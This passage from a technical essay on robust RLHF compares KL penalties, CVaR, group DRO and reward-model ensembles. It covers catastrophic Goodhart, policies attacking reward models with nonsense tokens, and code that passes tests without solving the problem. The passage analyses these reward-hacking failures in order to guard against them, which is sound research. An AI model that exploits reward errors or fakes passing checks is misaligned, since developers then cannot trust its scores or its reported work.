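How often a reward model makes very large errors therefore matters a lot. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the measured reward as the true quality V plus an error X. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For such errors, 𝔼_ref[exp(X/β)] is infinite at every β, so the adversary's set never includes them.

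Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then raise its measured reward without limit while its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero. The trick is to choose a high threshold t and move a share c/t of all responses above it. The mean rises by about c or more, however large t is. The table shows the cost for c = 10, when the chance that the error exceeds t is either t⁻³, which is heavy-tailed, or e⁻ᵗ, which is not:

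| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL divergence, tail t⁻³ | KL divergence, tail e⁻ᵗ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, a gain of 10 points requires a divergence of about 10, no matter how the policy achieves it. With the heavy tail, the same gain requires almost no divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot change it much, so the tuned model gets excellent scores but is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

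They also prove a result that favours the KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as β falls towards zero. But independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, the reward model scores outstanding and terrible responses exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Although these errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, nearly all of the very highest scores go to overrated middling responses, so selecting more strongly for high scores never raises average quality much above 1.

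Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge greatly from Llama, with a KL divergence of about 13, but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This evidence covers only two models and an incomplete search, but it suggests that heavy tails were not the usual problem in 2024. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality better explains the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found.

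Bounded rewards rule out catastrophic Goodhart. A pass/fail check can be wrong by at most one point, so the math and code training in the recent recipes avoids this failure with or without a KL penalty. Clipping a learned reward would also avoid it, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce an error of its own. For instance, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

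*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different regularizer, the Rényi divergence. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, so making a rare response vastly more likely has a large effect on it. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table it is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, while the KL divergence drops towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence caps the gain in measured reward when the chance of a reward above t falls like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails. The best policy under this limit also depends less on extreme scores. At order 2 a response's weight grows in proportion to its reward above a threshold, instead of exponentially.

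They tested the idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To create heavy tails, they raised the scores of a small reward model to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign and therefore the ranking of responses. They then judged the results with a stronger reward model. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then fell sharply as the policy moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which the policy attacked a reward model with nonsense tokens, gave the same pattern.

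These experiments show that the KL penalty can fail, but not that it usually does, because the heavy tails came from the transformation in one case and a deliberate attack in the other. The judge was also another reward model rather than people. And because the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence at orders above 1, the same β of 1 gives a heavier penalty, which may explain some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues propose a better regularizer rather than CVaR or min-max training, so their work weakens the case for the KL penalty more than the case for regularizers in general.

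### When β is zero

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty from parts of their training, and the worst-case guarantee goes with it. The two-response example shows how the guarantee changes as β falls:

| β | Probability of A | Largest loss on A that the policy hedges against | Guaranteed average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.488 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 0.620 |
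| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.069 | 0.931 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The guaranteed reward goes up only because the guarantee covers fewer and fewer errors. At β = 0 it assumes that A's reward is no lower than its measured value, so it gives no protection. A penalty that measures distance from the previous policy, as in Kimi K2, has a similar problem because its effective β falls with every step. After ten exact steps with a penalty weight of 1, the protection relative to the original model has dropped from the level in the second row to the level in the third.

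The reply is that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point even without a penalty, because the policy learns only from responses it already gives. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy a fixed set of good responses. When the two methods did about equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on the new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions with a low divergence.

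For example, suppose a check passes 25% of the reference model's answers to a problem. Many policies would always pass, including one that repeats a single memorized answer. The policy closest to the reference model keeps all the passing answers in their original proportions and makes each four times as likely, for a KL divergence of log 4, or about 1.4. An idealized training run that repeatedly multiplies the probability of passing answers and rescales reaches exactly this policy, even without a KL penalty. Real training only approximates it, partly because a plain gradient step favours the more common of two equally good answers and each batch contains only a few samples of each.

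Regularizers do provide some robustness. The inequality behind the KL guarantee holds for any policy, however the developer trained it, so a developer can apply it to the divergence measured after training. With a divergence of 1.4, errors in the set for β = 0.1 can reduce the average reward by at most 0.14. By keeping the model's earlier abilities, regularizers also help on prompts that are missing from the training data, which reweighting methods such as CVaR and group DRO cannot do.

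But nothing in the training goal keeps the divergence low, so it can grow over a long run, and the policy is then no longer the best choice against any adversary. Pari and colleagues also studied forgetting, not faulty rewards, and staying close to the original model does little to correct a faulty check. Suppose 1% of the reference model's solutions to a programming problem are genuine and another 0.1% pass the tests without solving it. The closest policy that always passes keeps the ten-to-one ratio of genuine solutions to fakes, so about 9% of its solutions are fakes, 91 times the share before training.

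## The view that worst-case objectives are too hard to optimize

A developer who wants more protection than a regularizer gives has to put the worst case into the training objective, which will probably make training harder. Training against an adversary can circle the solution or move away from it, and training on the worst outcomes leaves few samples to learn from. Like the case for regularizers, the view that this difficulty deters developers is an inference from theory, small experiments and the problems developers already have with ordinary reinforcement learning.

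### Why training against an adversary can diverge

The problem appears in a game with only two numbers. One player picks x to make the product xy small, and the other picks y to make it large. At x = y = 0 neither player can gain by moving alone, so this is the solution. Suppose both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

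When both equations are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, and x² + y² after the step is 1.01 times its value before. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, whatever the starting point, and 1,000 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The pair (x, y) circles the solution, but each step follows a straight line and so ends slightly outside the circle on which it began.

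Small changes to the procedure change the outcome completely:

| Procedure | Distance from the solution after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Simultaneous steps of 0.1 | 145 times the starting distance |
| Simultaneous steps of 0.01 | 1.05 times |
| Alternating steps of 0.1 | within about 5% of the starting distance |
| Simultaneous steps of 0.1, with 0.05x² − 0.05y² added to the game | 0.007 times |

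With alternating steps, the second player responds to the new x instead of the old one, and the pair keeps circling the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance. The added terms in the last row penalize both players for large values. At this step size, terms about half as strong would be the threshold between converging and diverging.

Some of this carries over to neural networks. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) study games in which each player is a network. Simultaneous updates can diverge there too, even when the networks have only two layers. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating updates reach the solution if the game includes a strongly convex term for each player, which plays the role of x² and y² above, and if the two-layer networks start from random weights and are wide enough. The required width grows with the cube of the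 number of training examples. The theorem does not apply to language models, which have dozens of layers and start from pretrained weights. However, the paper notes that simple gradient methods often converge in practice on games that have no convergence guarantee.

Most tail objectives for language models also have a much simpler adversary than a second network. In group DRO, the adversary only has to pick the group with the highest loss, so a developer who knows the current losses has no second network to train. For example, a model might have a single parameter θ and two groups with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = 0, where both losses are 1. Gradient steps of size 0.1 on whichever group is worse eventually alternate between θ = 0.11 and θ = −0.11, where the worst-group loss is 1.23. The steps don't converge, but they don't diverge either, and smaller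 steps narrow the jumps. The harder problem for language models is identifying the worst group, since every estimate of a group's loss requires samples.

### How fragile average-reward training already is

TMax, a recipe Lambert co-wrote for training terminal agents, is one of the better-documented cases of instability. Terminal agents are models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on about 13,500 such tasks, rewarding only the outcome. The recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 21% to 33%, but runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, suddenly losing performance and not recovering.

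Ivison and colleagues made three changes to prevent this. They kept the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, in 32-bit arithmetic, because lower precision caused large disagreements between the generation and training software. They raised the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 and cut the number of prompts from 32 to 8, keeping the batch at 256 responses. They also made the sandboxes, the isolated computers on which the agent's commands run, more reliable. They were surprised that training could collapse at 300 steps with noisier sandboxes but run smoothly to 1,000 with less noisy ones.

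Lambert adds in his lecture that the instabilities grew when a task took more than 10 turns and were absent when it took fewer than 5. The team tried a small KL penalty, which would have made training somewhat more stable, but dropped it because it lowered reward more than they would accept.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, needed more fixes to train a much larger model, a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent at Tencent. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 8 of 256 blocks of parameters in each layer for each token. Rounding differences between the generation and training software can change which blocks are used, so that training updates parameters that weren't used to produce the response. Yang and colleagues recorded the blocks used in generation and reused them in training. Together with a similar fix for the tokens themselves, this cut the average gap in log-probability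 from 0.021 to 0.013. They also turned off the KL penalty, because the reference model selects its own blocks and the penalty would partly measure differences in block selection.

Yang and colleagues' first run with a pass/fail reward never beat the supervised model it was compared with. One weakness was the critic, a second network that predicts the final reward to provide a baseline for each update. At the start of that run, its errors varied about 35 times as much as the rewards. After the team trained the critic in advance and gave partial credit for each check a response passed, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 went from 49.4% to 64.0%.

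Neither team tried a tail objective, and most of their problems came from software mismatches and noisy measurements, which would affect any objective. But both teams found that modest amounts of noise could determine whether a run succeeded, and a tail objective adds noise.

### Too few samples in the tail

In TMax, each update uses 32 responses to each of 8 prompts. The worst 5% is 1.6 responses per prompt, or about 13 if the developer pools all 256. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an update computed from only the worst 5% is roughly 4.5 times as noisy, if those responses vary as much as the others. Removing the extra noise would take 20 times as many responses, or 640 per prompt.

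Generating twenty times as many responses is expensive for agents. Ivison and colleagues estimate that renting commercial sandboxes for one run of the 9-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $3,150. With twenty times as many responses, the sandboxes alone would cost about $63,000, even for this small model. Their early experiments also suggest that training on only a few responses per prompt could be unstable. Runs with 8 responses per prompt were more prone to collapse than runs with 32, and training on only the worst 5% of 32 responses would use fewer than 2 per prompt.

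The T1 training setup samples one response per task, so there is no tail within a prompt. To save time, it starts 560 attempts per step, keeps the first 512 to finish and discards the other 48. A 5% tail of the 560 would be 28 attempts. If slow attempts are more likely to fail, which seems plausible but which Yang and colleagues do not report, discarding them removes many of the responses that a tail objective would need.

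Very rare failures are harder still. A failure that happens once in a million responses appears about ten times in ten million samples. A TMax run of 500 steps trains on 128,000 responses, so it has a 12% chance of including the failure at all, and ten million samples would take 78 such runs. A 5% CVaR would also give those ten failures little weight, because the tail would contain 500,000 responses, nearly all of them ordinary bad answers. If the failures scored 100 points below the rest of the tail, they would lower its average by 0.002 points. To give them substantial weight, a developer would need an α near one in a million, and the update would then depend on about ten responses.

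This last difficulty also affects average-reward training, since a model trained that way would not encounter the failure either. The remedy in both cases is to add red-team prompts. The sampling argument is strongest against moderate tails, such as the worst 5%, where average-reward training has enough data and CVaR does not.

### Pass/fail rewards

Many of the rewards in current training are pass/fail checks, and for these CVaR has an awkward property. Suppose the model fails a prompt with probability f. To find the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, fill that fraction with failures first and use passes only for what remains. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0,

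$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f \ge \alpha, \\ 1 - f/\alpha & \text{if } f < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

At α = 5%, this gives:

| Pass rate on the prompt | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 96% | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 |

On a single prompt, CVaR is either flat or rises with the average, so it never gives a higher score to a model with a lower pass rate. It changes only the strength of the training signal, and the change is unhelpful because the signal is zero until the model passes 95% of the time and then 20 times as strong as for the average. A developer who applied CVaR to each prompt and then averaged over prompts would be training only on prompts that the model already passed more than 95% of the time.

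Pooling the responses to all prompts does not help, because the pooled rewards are still zeros and ones. The formula then depends only on the overall failure rate, and training gets no signal until more than 95% of the pooled responses pass.

With pass/fail rewards, a tail objective can therefore differ from the average only if it compares whole prompts or groups by their pass rates, as group DRO does. But the developer has to estimate pass rates from a limited number of responses. If eight prompts all have a true pass rate of 50% and the developer samples 32 responses to each, the lowest measured pass rate will typically be about 37%. An objective that concentrates on the worst prompt would often focus on one that scored lowest by chance. Group DRO has less of this problem when it uses a few groups with many prompts each.

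Graded rewards such as T1's avoid the flat region because one failed attempt can score higher than another. But they cause a different problem when tasks differ in size. Yang and colleagues give 0.05 points for each check passed, and their median task has four checks. A perfect answer to such a task scores 0.2, while a half-finished answer to a task with 20 checks scores 0.5. In average-reward training, this deliberately gives more credit for more work, but under a pooled CVaR the perfect answer would count as one of the bad outcomes.

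In a 2022 paper on risk-averse reinforcement learning, Ido Greenberg and colleagues described the flat region more generally and called it "blindness to success". Early in training, the worst outcomes are nearly all failures of the same kind, so an algorithm that learns only from them discards the few successful attempts it needs to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues proposed starting with the average reward and gradually making the objective risk-averse, and also sampling difficult conditions more often. Chaudhary and colleagues use a similar gradual schedule for language models. Blindness to success is an obstacle to training on CVaR from the first step, but it has a workable solution when the reward is graded. With a pass/fail reward, a schedule only postpones the problem, because the signal vanishes as soon as α falls below the failure rate.

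### Group DRO on large networks

Group DRO had problems before anyone applied it to language models. When Sagawa and colleagues tested it on image and text classifiers in 2019, they found that large networks can fit every training example, including those of the smallest group. The training loss is then close to zero for all groups, so minimizing the worst group's loss instead of the average makes little difference, and the worst group's accuracy on new data remains poor. With much stronger regularization than usual, either a heavy penalty on large weights or early stopping, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

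In these experiments, neither a regularizer nor a tail objective was enough alone, which is a reason to doubt that group DRO can simply replace a KL penalty. The result also transfers imperfectly to reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses at every step and cannot drive the loss to zero by memorizing a fixed answer. Worst-case losses are also sensitive to mislabelled data.

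Another early use of group DRO ran it only on a small stand-in for the main model. *DoReMi* (2023), by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Google and Stanford University, used it to decide how much of each kind of text, such as web pages, books or code, a model should see in pretraining. They trained a 280-million-parameter model with group DRO, comparing its loss on each kind of text with that of a reference model of the same size so that inherently difficult text would not dominate. They then averaged the resulting weights over the run and used them as fixed data proportions to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the ordinary average loss. That model reached the accuracy of a baseline trained on the original proportions in 2.6 times fewer steps.

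The approach runs the min-max optimization only on a model about a thirtieth of the size, but it works only if one set of data proportions suits the whole run. That is doubtful in post-training, because the source on which the model does worst keeps changing.

### Trials on language models in 2026

In October 2026, Zang and colleagues measured how often the worst source changes. It switched on average 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in reinforcement learning, and individual experiments ranged from 0 to 124 switches. Frequent switching makes information about a source go out of date quickly, but it is not necessarily a sign of failure. In the example with two groups and one parameter, the worst group changes at every step once training is close to the lowest possible worst-case loss, because the two losses are then nearly equal.

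Earlier methods dealt with this by re-evaluating stored examples with the current model, or by first training a specialist model for every source as a baseline. Both require a lot of computation. Zang and colleagues instead use a bandit rule, which chooses among options whose value can be learned only by trying them. Each step draws a batch from a single source and updates the model on it. The rule keeps a running average of every source's loss, adds a bonus for sources it has not sampled lately and picks the source with the highest total. If the running average discounts old observations by 1% per step, a source that goes unsampled for 69 steps has its effective number of samples halved, and its bonus grows by 41%. The rule needs no extra model evaluations. In one DPO test, a training step took 21.94 seconds, versus 21.90 with uniform sampling.

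They compared the rule, DUCB-OGD, with uniform sampling on models of several families. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Model | Worst source, uniform → bandit rule | Average, uniform → bandit rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 → 28.5 | 39.4 → 37.9 |
| Supervised | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 25.3 |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 → 79.3 | 80.5 → 81.6 |
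| DPO | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 → 77.4 | 81.1 → 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 → 21.8 | 29.0 → 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, common-sense questions | GLM4-9B | 77.9 → 84.9 | 84.1 → 87.7 |

The worst source improved in all six settings, and in five of them the rule also beat every other sampling method tested. The gain in the Qwen2.5-3B experiment was 2.6 points over three runs, with an uncertainty of about 1 point, so the improvements of 1 to 2 points in supervised fine-tuning may be partly noise. Because the rule reacts to short-term changes in reward, Zang and colleagues added extra smoothing and forced it to revisit neglected sources. Still, none of these problems resembles the divergence in the xy game.

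In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues group problems by difficulty instead of by source. Their program tracks how often the model solves each mathematics problem in at least one of eight attempts, sorts the problems into bins by that rate, and moves a problem to another bin only when its rate has clearly crossed the boundary. An adversary then gives more weight in the updates to bins with a high recent loss, with a correction so that bins don't get more weight just for being large. On Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was higher than with ordinary GRPO by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% respectively, in relative terms rather than percentage points.

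The trial is good evidence that adaptive reweighting can train stably at this size, but it is less clear whether it is evidence for worst-case training. The headline figures measure overall success, not success on the hardest group. The paper also defines the loss that guides the adversary as GRPO's training objective with the sign reversed, plus a KL penalty, rather than as a failure rate. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's responses, so before the model changes, the reward part of this loss is zero both for a prompt the model always solves and for one it rarely solves. The adversary therefore responds to how the updates are going as much as to how badly the model performs. In practice the weight moved to what Panaganti and colleagues call the "reasoning frontier", the problems from which the model was learning most efficiently.

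A second method in the same paper addresses the sampling problem. It leaves the weights unchanged and gives more attempts to difficult prompts and fewer to solved ones, keeping the average number per prompt the same. The update is least noisy when the number of attempts grows with the square root of the variance, so a bin with four times the variance gets twice the attempts. This method raised the same measure by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. A developer can therefore take more samples where they are most informative without adopting a worst-case objective.

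Another approach optimizes for the worst case within each response. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) split each response into at most eight spans, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%. An adversary shifts weight towards the spans with the highest loss, within a limit on how far the weights may depart from the original ones. In one version, the limit is on the KL divergence, and the worst weights have an exact formula with one unknown, which the program solves for in every batch. In the other, the training loss is the mean of the span losses plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Neither version requires training a second network, and runs took 16% to 17% longer than with RTO, the token-level method they build on.

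With Llama3-8B on mathematics, the best gain on the MATH-500 benchmark was 4.4 points over RTO. With Qwen3-8B on code the results were more mixed:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTO | 87.8 | 60.6 | 37.8 |
| Robust, KL version | 85.4 | 70.2 | 40.5 |
| Robust, standard-deviation version | 88.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.8 | 69.4 | 40.5 |

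Both robust versions did much better than RTO on MBPP, but plain supervised fine-tuning did too, so much of their gain reflects RTO's weak performance.

The adversary in these experiments is also mild. If the losses follow a bell curve, the limits that Jin and colleagues chose let it raise the average loss by at most 0.32 standard deviations in one version and about 0.14 in the other. A 5% CVaR on the same losses would be 2.06 standard deviations above the average. Their stable training is therefore weak evidence of how training would behave under an objective that severe.

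### What the guarantees assume

Proofs that methods for optimizing worst-case objectives work rest on conditions that language models do not meet, or cover only part of the training process. Several assume that the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. This rules out separate valleys where training could get stuck, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

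| Result | What the proof covers | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Convergence of a game between two networks | Losses strongly convex in the networks' outputs; wide two-layer networks; alternating updates |
| Zang and colleagues | The worst source's loss approaches the best achievable | Every source's loss convex in the parameters |
| Jin and colleagues | Exact worst-case weights for the spans of one batch | Finite losses; the proof does not cover convergence over a run |

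Even when its conditions hold, the guarantee that Zang and colleagues prove gives only slow convergence. The gap to the best achievable worst case shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many steps. The guarantee also applies to a weighted average of the parameters over the run, whereas developers usually release a model from a single point in training. Panaganti and colleagues prove a guarantee for a softened version of the worst-group objective, in which a group's weight grows exponentially with its loss.

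The lack of a proof does not by itself count against tail objectives. The average reward of a neural network is not convex in its parameters either, and developers train on it because it usually works in practice. They have much less experience with tail objectives. The three trials from 2026 used models of at most 9 billion parameters, on puzzles, mathematics, code and short questions. TMax's instabilities did not appear in tasks with fewer than 5 turns, so trials like these would probably not have encountered them. T1's agent takes up to 300 turns per task, and nobody appears to have published a test of a worst-case objective on tasks that long.

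## The view that no one can specify the right worst case

Average-reward training needs only a dataset, which the developer already has. Worst-case training also needs an uncertainty set, which defines the cases that count, and different sets produce different models. If nobody knows which set is right, average reward is a sensible default. The claim that this deters developers is again an inference, but researchers who build robust training methods often describe the difficulty of choosing a set.

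A developer could define the worst case over nearby prompt distributions, groups of users, adversarial inputs or plausible reward functions. Any of these sets can be too small or too large. The KL penalty also implies an uncertainty set, but the developer never has to specify it.

### Prompt distributions near the training data

One option is to include every prompt distribution within a certain radius of the training distribution. The developer then has to choose the radius and how to measure distance. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) derives training methods for three distances. The KL and chi-squared divergences compare the probability of each example under the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

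The same radius means different things under different distances. Take the earlier example of five equally common prompts that score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2 and average 6.4:

| Distance | Worst-case average at radius 0.1 | Radius at which only the worst prompt counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 5.6 | 4 |
| KL divergence | 5.3 | 1.6 |

At the radii in the last column, the adversary can put all the weight on the prompt that scores 2, so training ignores the other four. That would be a waste if that prompt were a vague question that no model could answer well.

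Like CVaR, a KL or chi-squared set cannot cover new kinds of prompts. A Wasserstein set can, but only if the developer defines a distance between prompts. A distance based on wording would put "how do I kill a Python process?" very close to "how do I kill a python?", even though the two questions mean different things.

A developer with millions of users can estimate a reasonable radius from how much the mix of prompts has changed in the past, but past changes are a poor guide to what users will ask of a new feature.

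### Groups of users

Group DRO replaces the distance with a list of groups that someone has to specify. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, note that group labels are expensive and good grouping criteria are hard to find. Reinforcement learning makes grouping harder because the responses change as the policy does.

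If the groups are too broad, a group's average can hide low scores within it. Suppose users who write in Spanish get an average score of 80, but the tenth of them who use a regional variety get 35 and the rest get 85. Group DRO uses only the 80. If the groups are too narrow, the lowest score is often low by chance.

A single very difficult group can also determine the worst-case objective. If no model could score above 40 on one group, then once the policy reaches 40 there, raising another group's score from 60 to 90 doesn't improve the objective.

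Scores must also be comparable between groups. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. They raise this as a problem for ensembles, since the minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. The problem also applies to methods such as *MaxMin-RLHF*, which fit a separate reward function to each group. Adding 10 to one group's rewards could change which group counts as worst off without changing how well the rewards fit the preference data.

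Eisenstein and colleagues solve this for ensembles by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero, which gives the models a common zero point. For groups of people, a common zero point would only be a convention, because two groups' scores could both average zero even if one group found the model much less useful.

### Adversarial inputs

Worst-case reasoning fits attackers well, because an attacker searches for the worst case. In image recognition, researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel only slightly, which leaves the correct label the same. Text has no such natural limit, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite or a translation can preserve it.

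Worst-case training needs a set of prompts over which to take the worst case. If the set is a list of known attacks, attackers can use others. If it contains everything an attacker could type, the training program cannot search all of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. The set also needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, because a model trained only on harmful prompts does best by refusing everything.

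Still, developers already write partial specifications of the worst case. Moonshot tested Kimi K2 by combining a list of harmful topics with a list of attack strategies, and a company can use the same lists to define groups in training. So for harmful requests, the difficulty of specifying the worst case is a weak explanation for the lack of worst-case training.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have studied worst cases over reward functions more than any other kind. The usual set is an ensemble of reward models, such as the five that Coste and colleagues trained on the same data with different random seeds. They measured overoptimization against a "true" reward from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which replaced human judges and also labelled the preference data. In one condition, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The models in the ensemble,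 with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments, scored the responses of a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

They optimized the policy in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, ensembles improved true quality over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum score or subtracting a variance penalty prevented overoptimization completely, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

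Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the summaries selected by a single reward model above the original policy's in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores worked worse overall than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

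Some errors were shared by every reward model in an ensemble. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble itself. On a summarization task, outputs became twice as long. Taking the minimum of five scores doesn't help when all five models overrate lists. Eisenstein and colleagues think this happens because the models disagree on borderline cases but extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses unlike the training data. The set of reward functions is then too small because it does not contain the true one.

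Later work mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers, ensembles that give each member a small add-on module, and a method that averages the members' parameters into a single model. Averaging the parameters uses the least memory, but it leaves only one model, so there is no disagreement between members to measure.

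In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at ByteDance, which builds large models, argue that keeping several reward models in memory is impractical for models of that size. Their method, AdvPO, keeps one reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer. The uncertainty set contains all weights within a certain distance of the fitted ones. The resulting error bar for a response is wider when there is less similar preference data. With 10,000 responses of one kind and 100 of an unrelated kind, the error bar is about ten times as wide for the second kind.

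This addresses extrapolation, because the error bar grows for unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such sets cover only the uncertainty from having too few comparisons. If the pretrained network represents padded lists and useful lists in nearly the same way, the score can be wrong even when the error bar is narrow.

AdvPO also uses one unfavourable reward function for the whole policy, whereas an ensemble minimum can use a different one for each response. Suppose one reward model scores response A 1 and response B 0, and another does the reverse. A policy that gives each response half the time earns an average of 0.5 under either model, but the ensemble minimum scores both responses 0, so it gives the policy 0.

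### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p over its possible values. For an ensemble, p gives every member's score the same probability. An adversary may replace p with another distribution q but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The score of the response is then

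$$\tilde r = \min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each value by exp(−r/β) and rescaling. For this q, log(q/p) equals −r/β − log 𝔼_p[exp(−r/β)]. Substituting it into the middle expression cancels 𝔼_q[r] and leaves the right-hand side, which is called the entropic risk measure.

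Suppose that eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The table also shows the variance approximation, which subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean:

| β | Weight the adversary gives the two low scores | Entropic risk measure | Variance approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
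| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.6 |

As β grows, the measure approaches the mean, and as β falls towards zero, it approaches the minimum. The variance approximation is the penalty that Coste and colleagues used, with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. Here they don't, and at β = 0.1 the approximation falls below any model's score. A response that all ten models score −2 has no variance, so it keeps its score of −2 and ranks above this one, even though every model prefers this one. (Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when they estimate the variance, which gives −2.96.)

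They still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate anything more detailed. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

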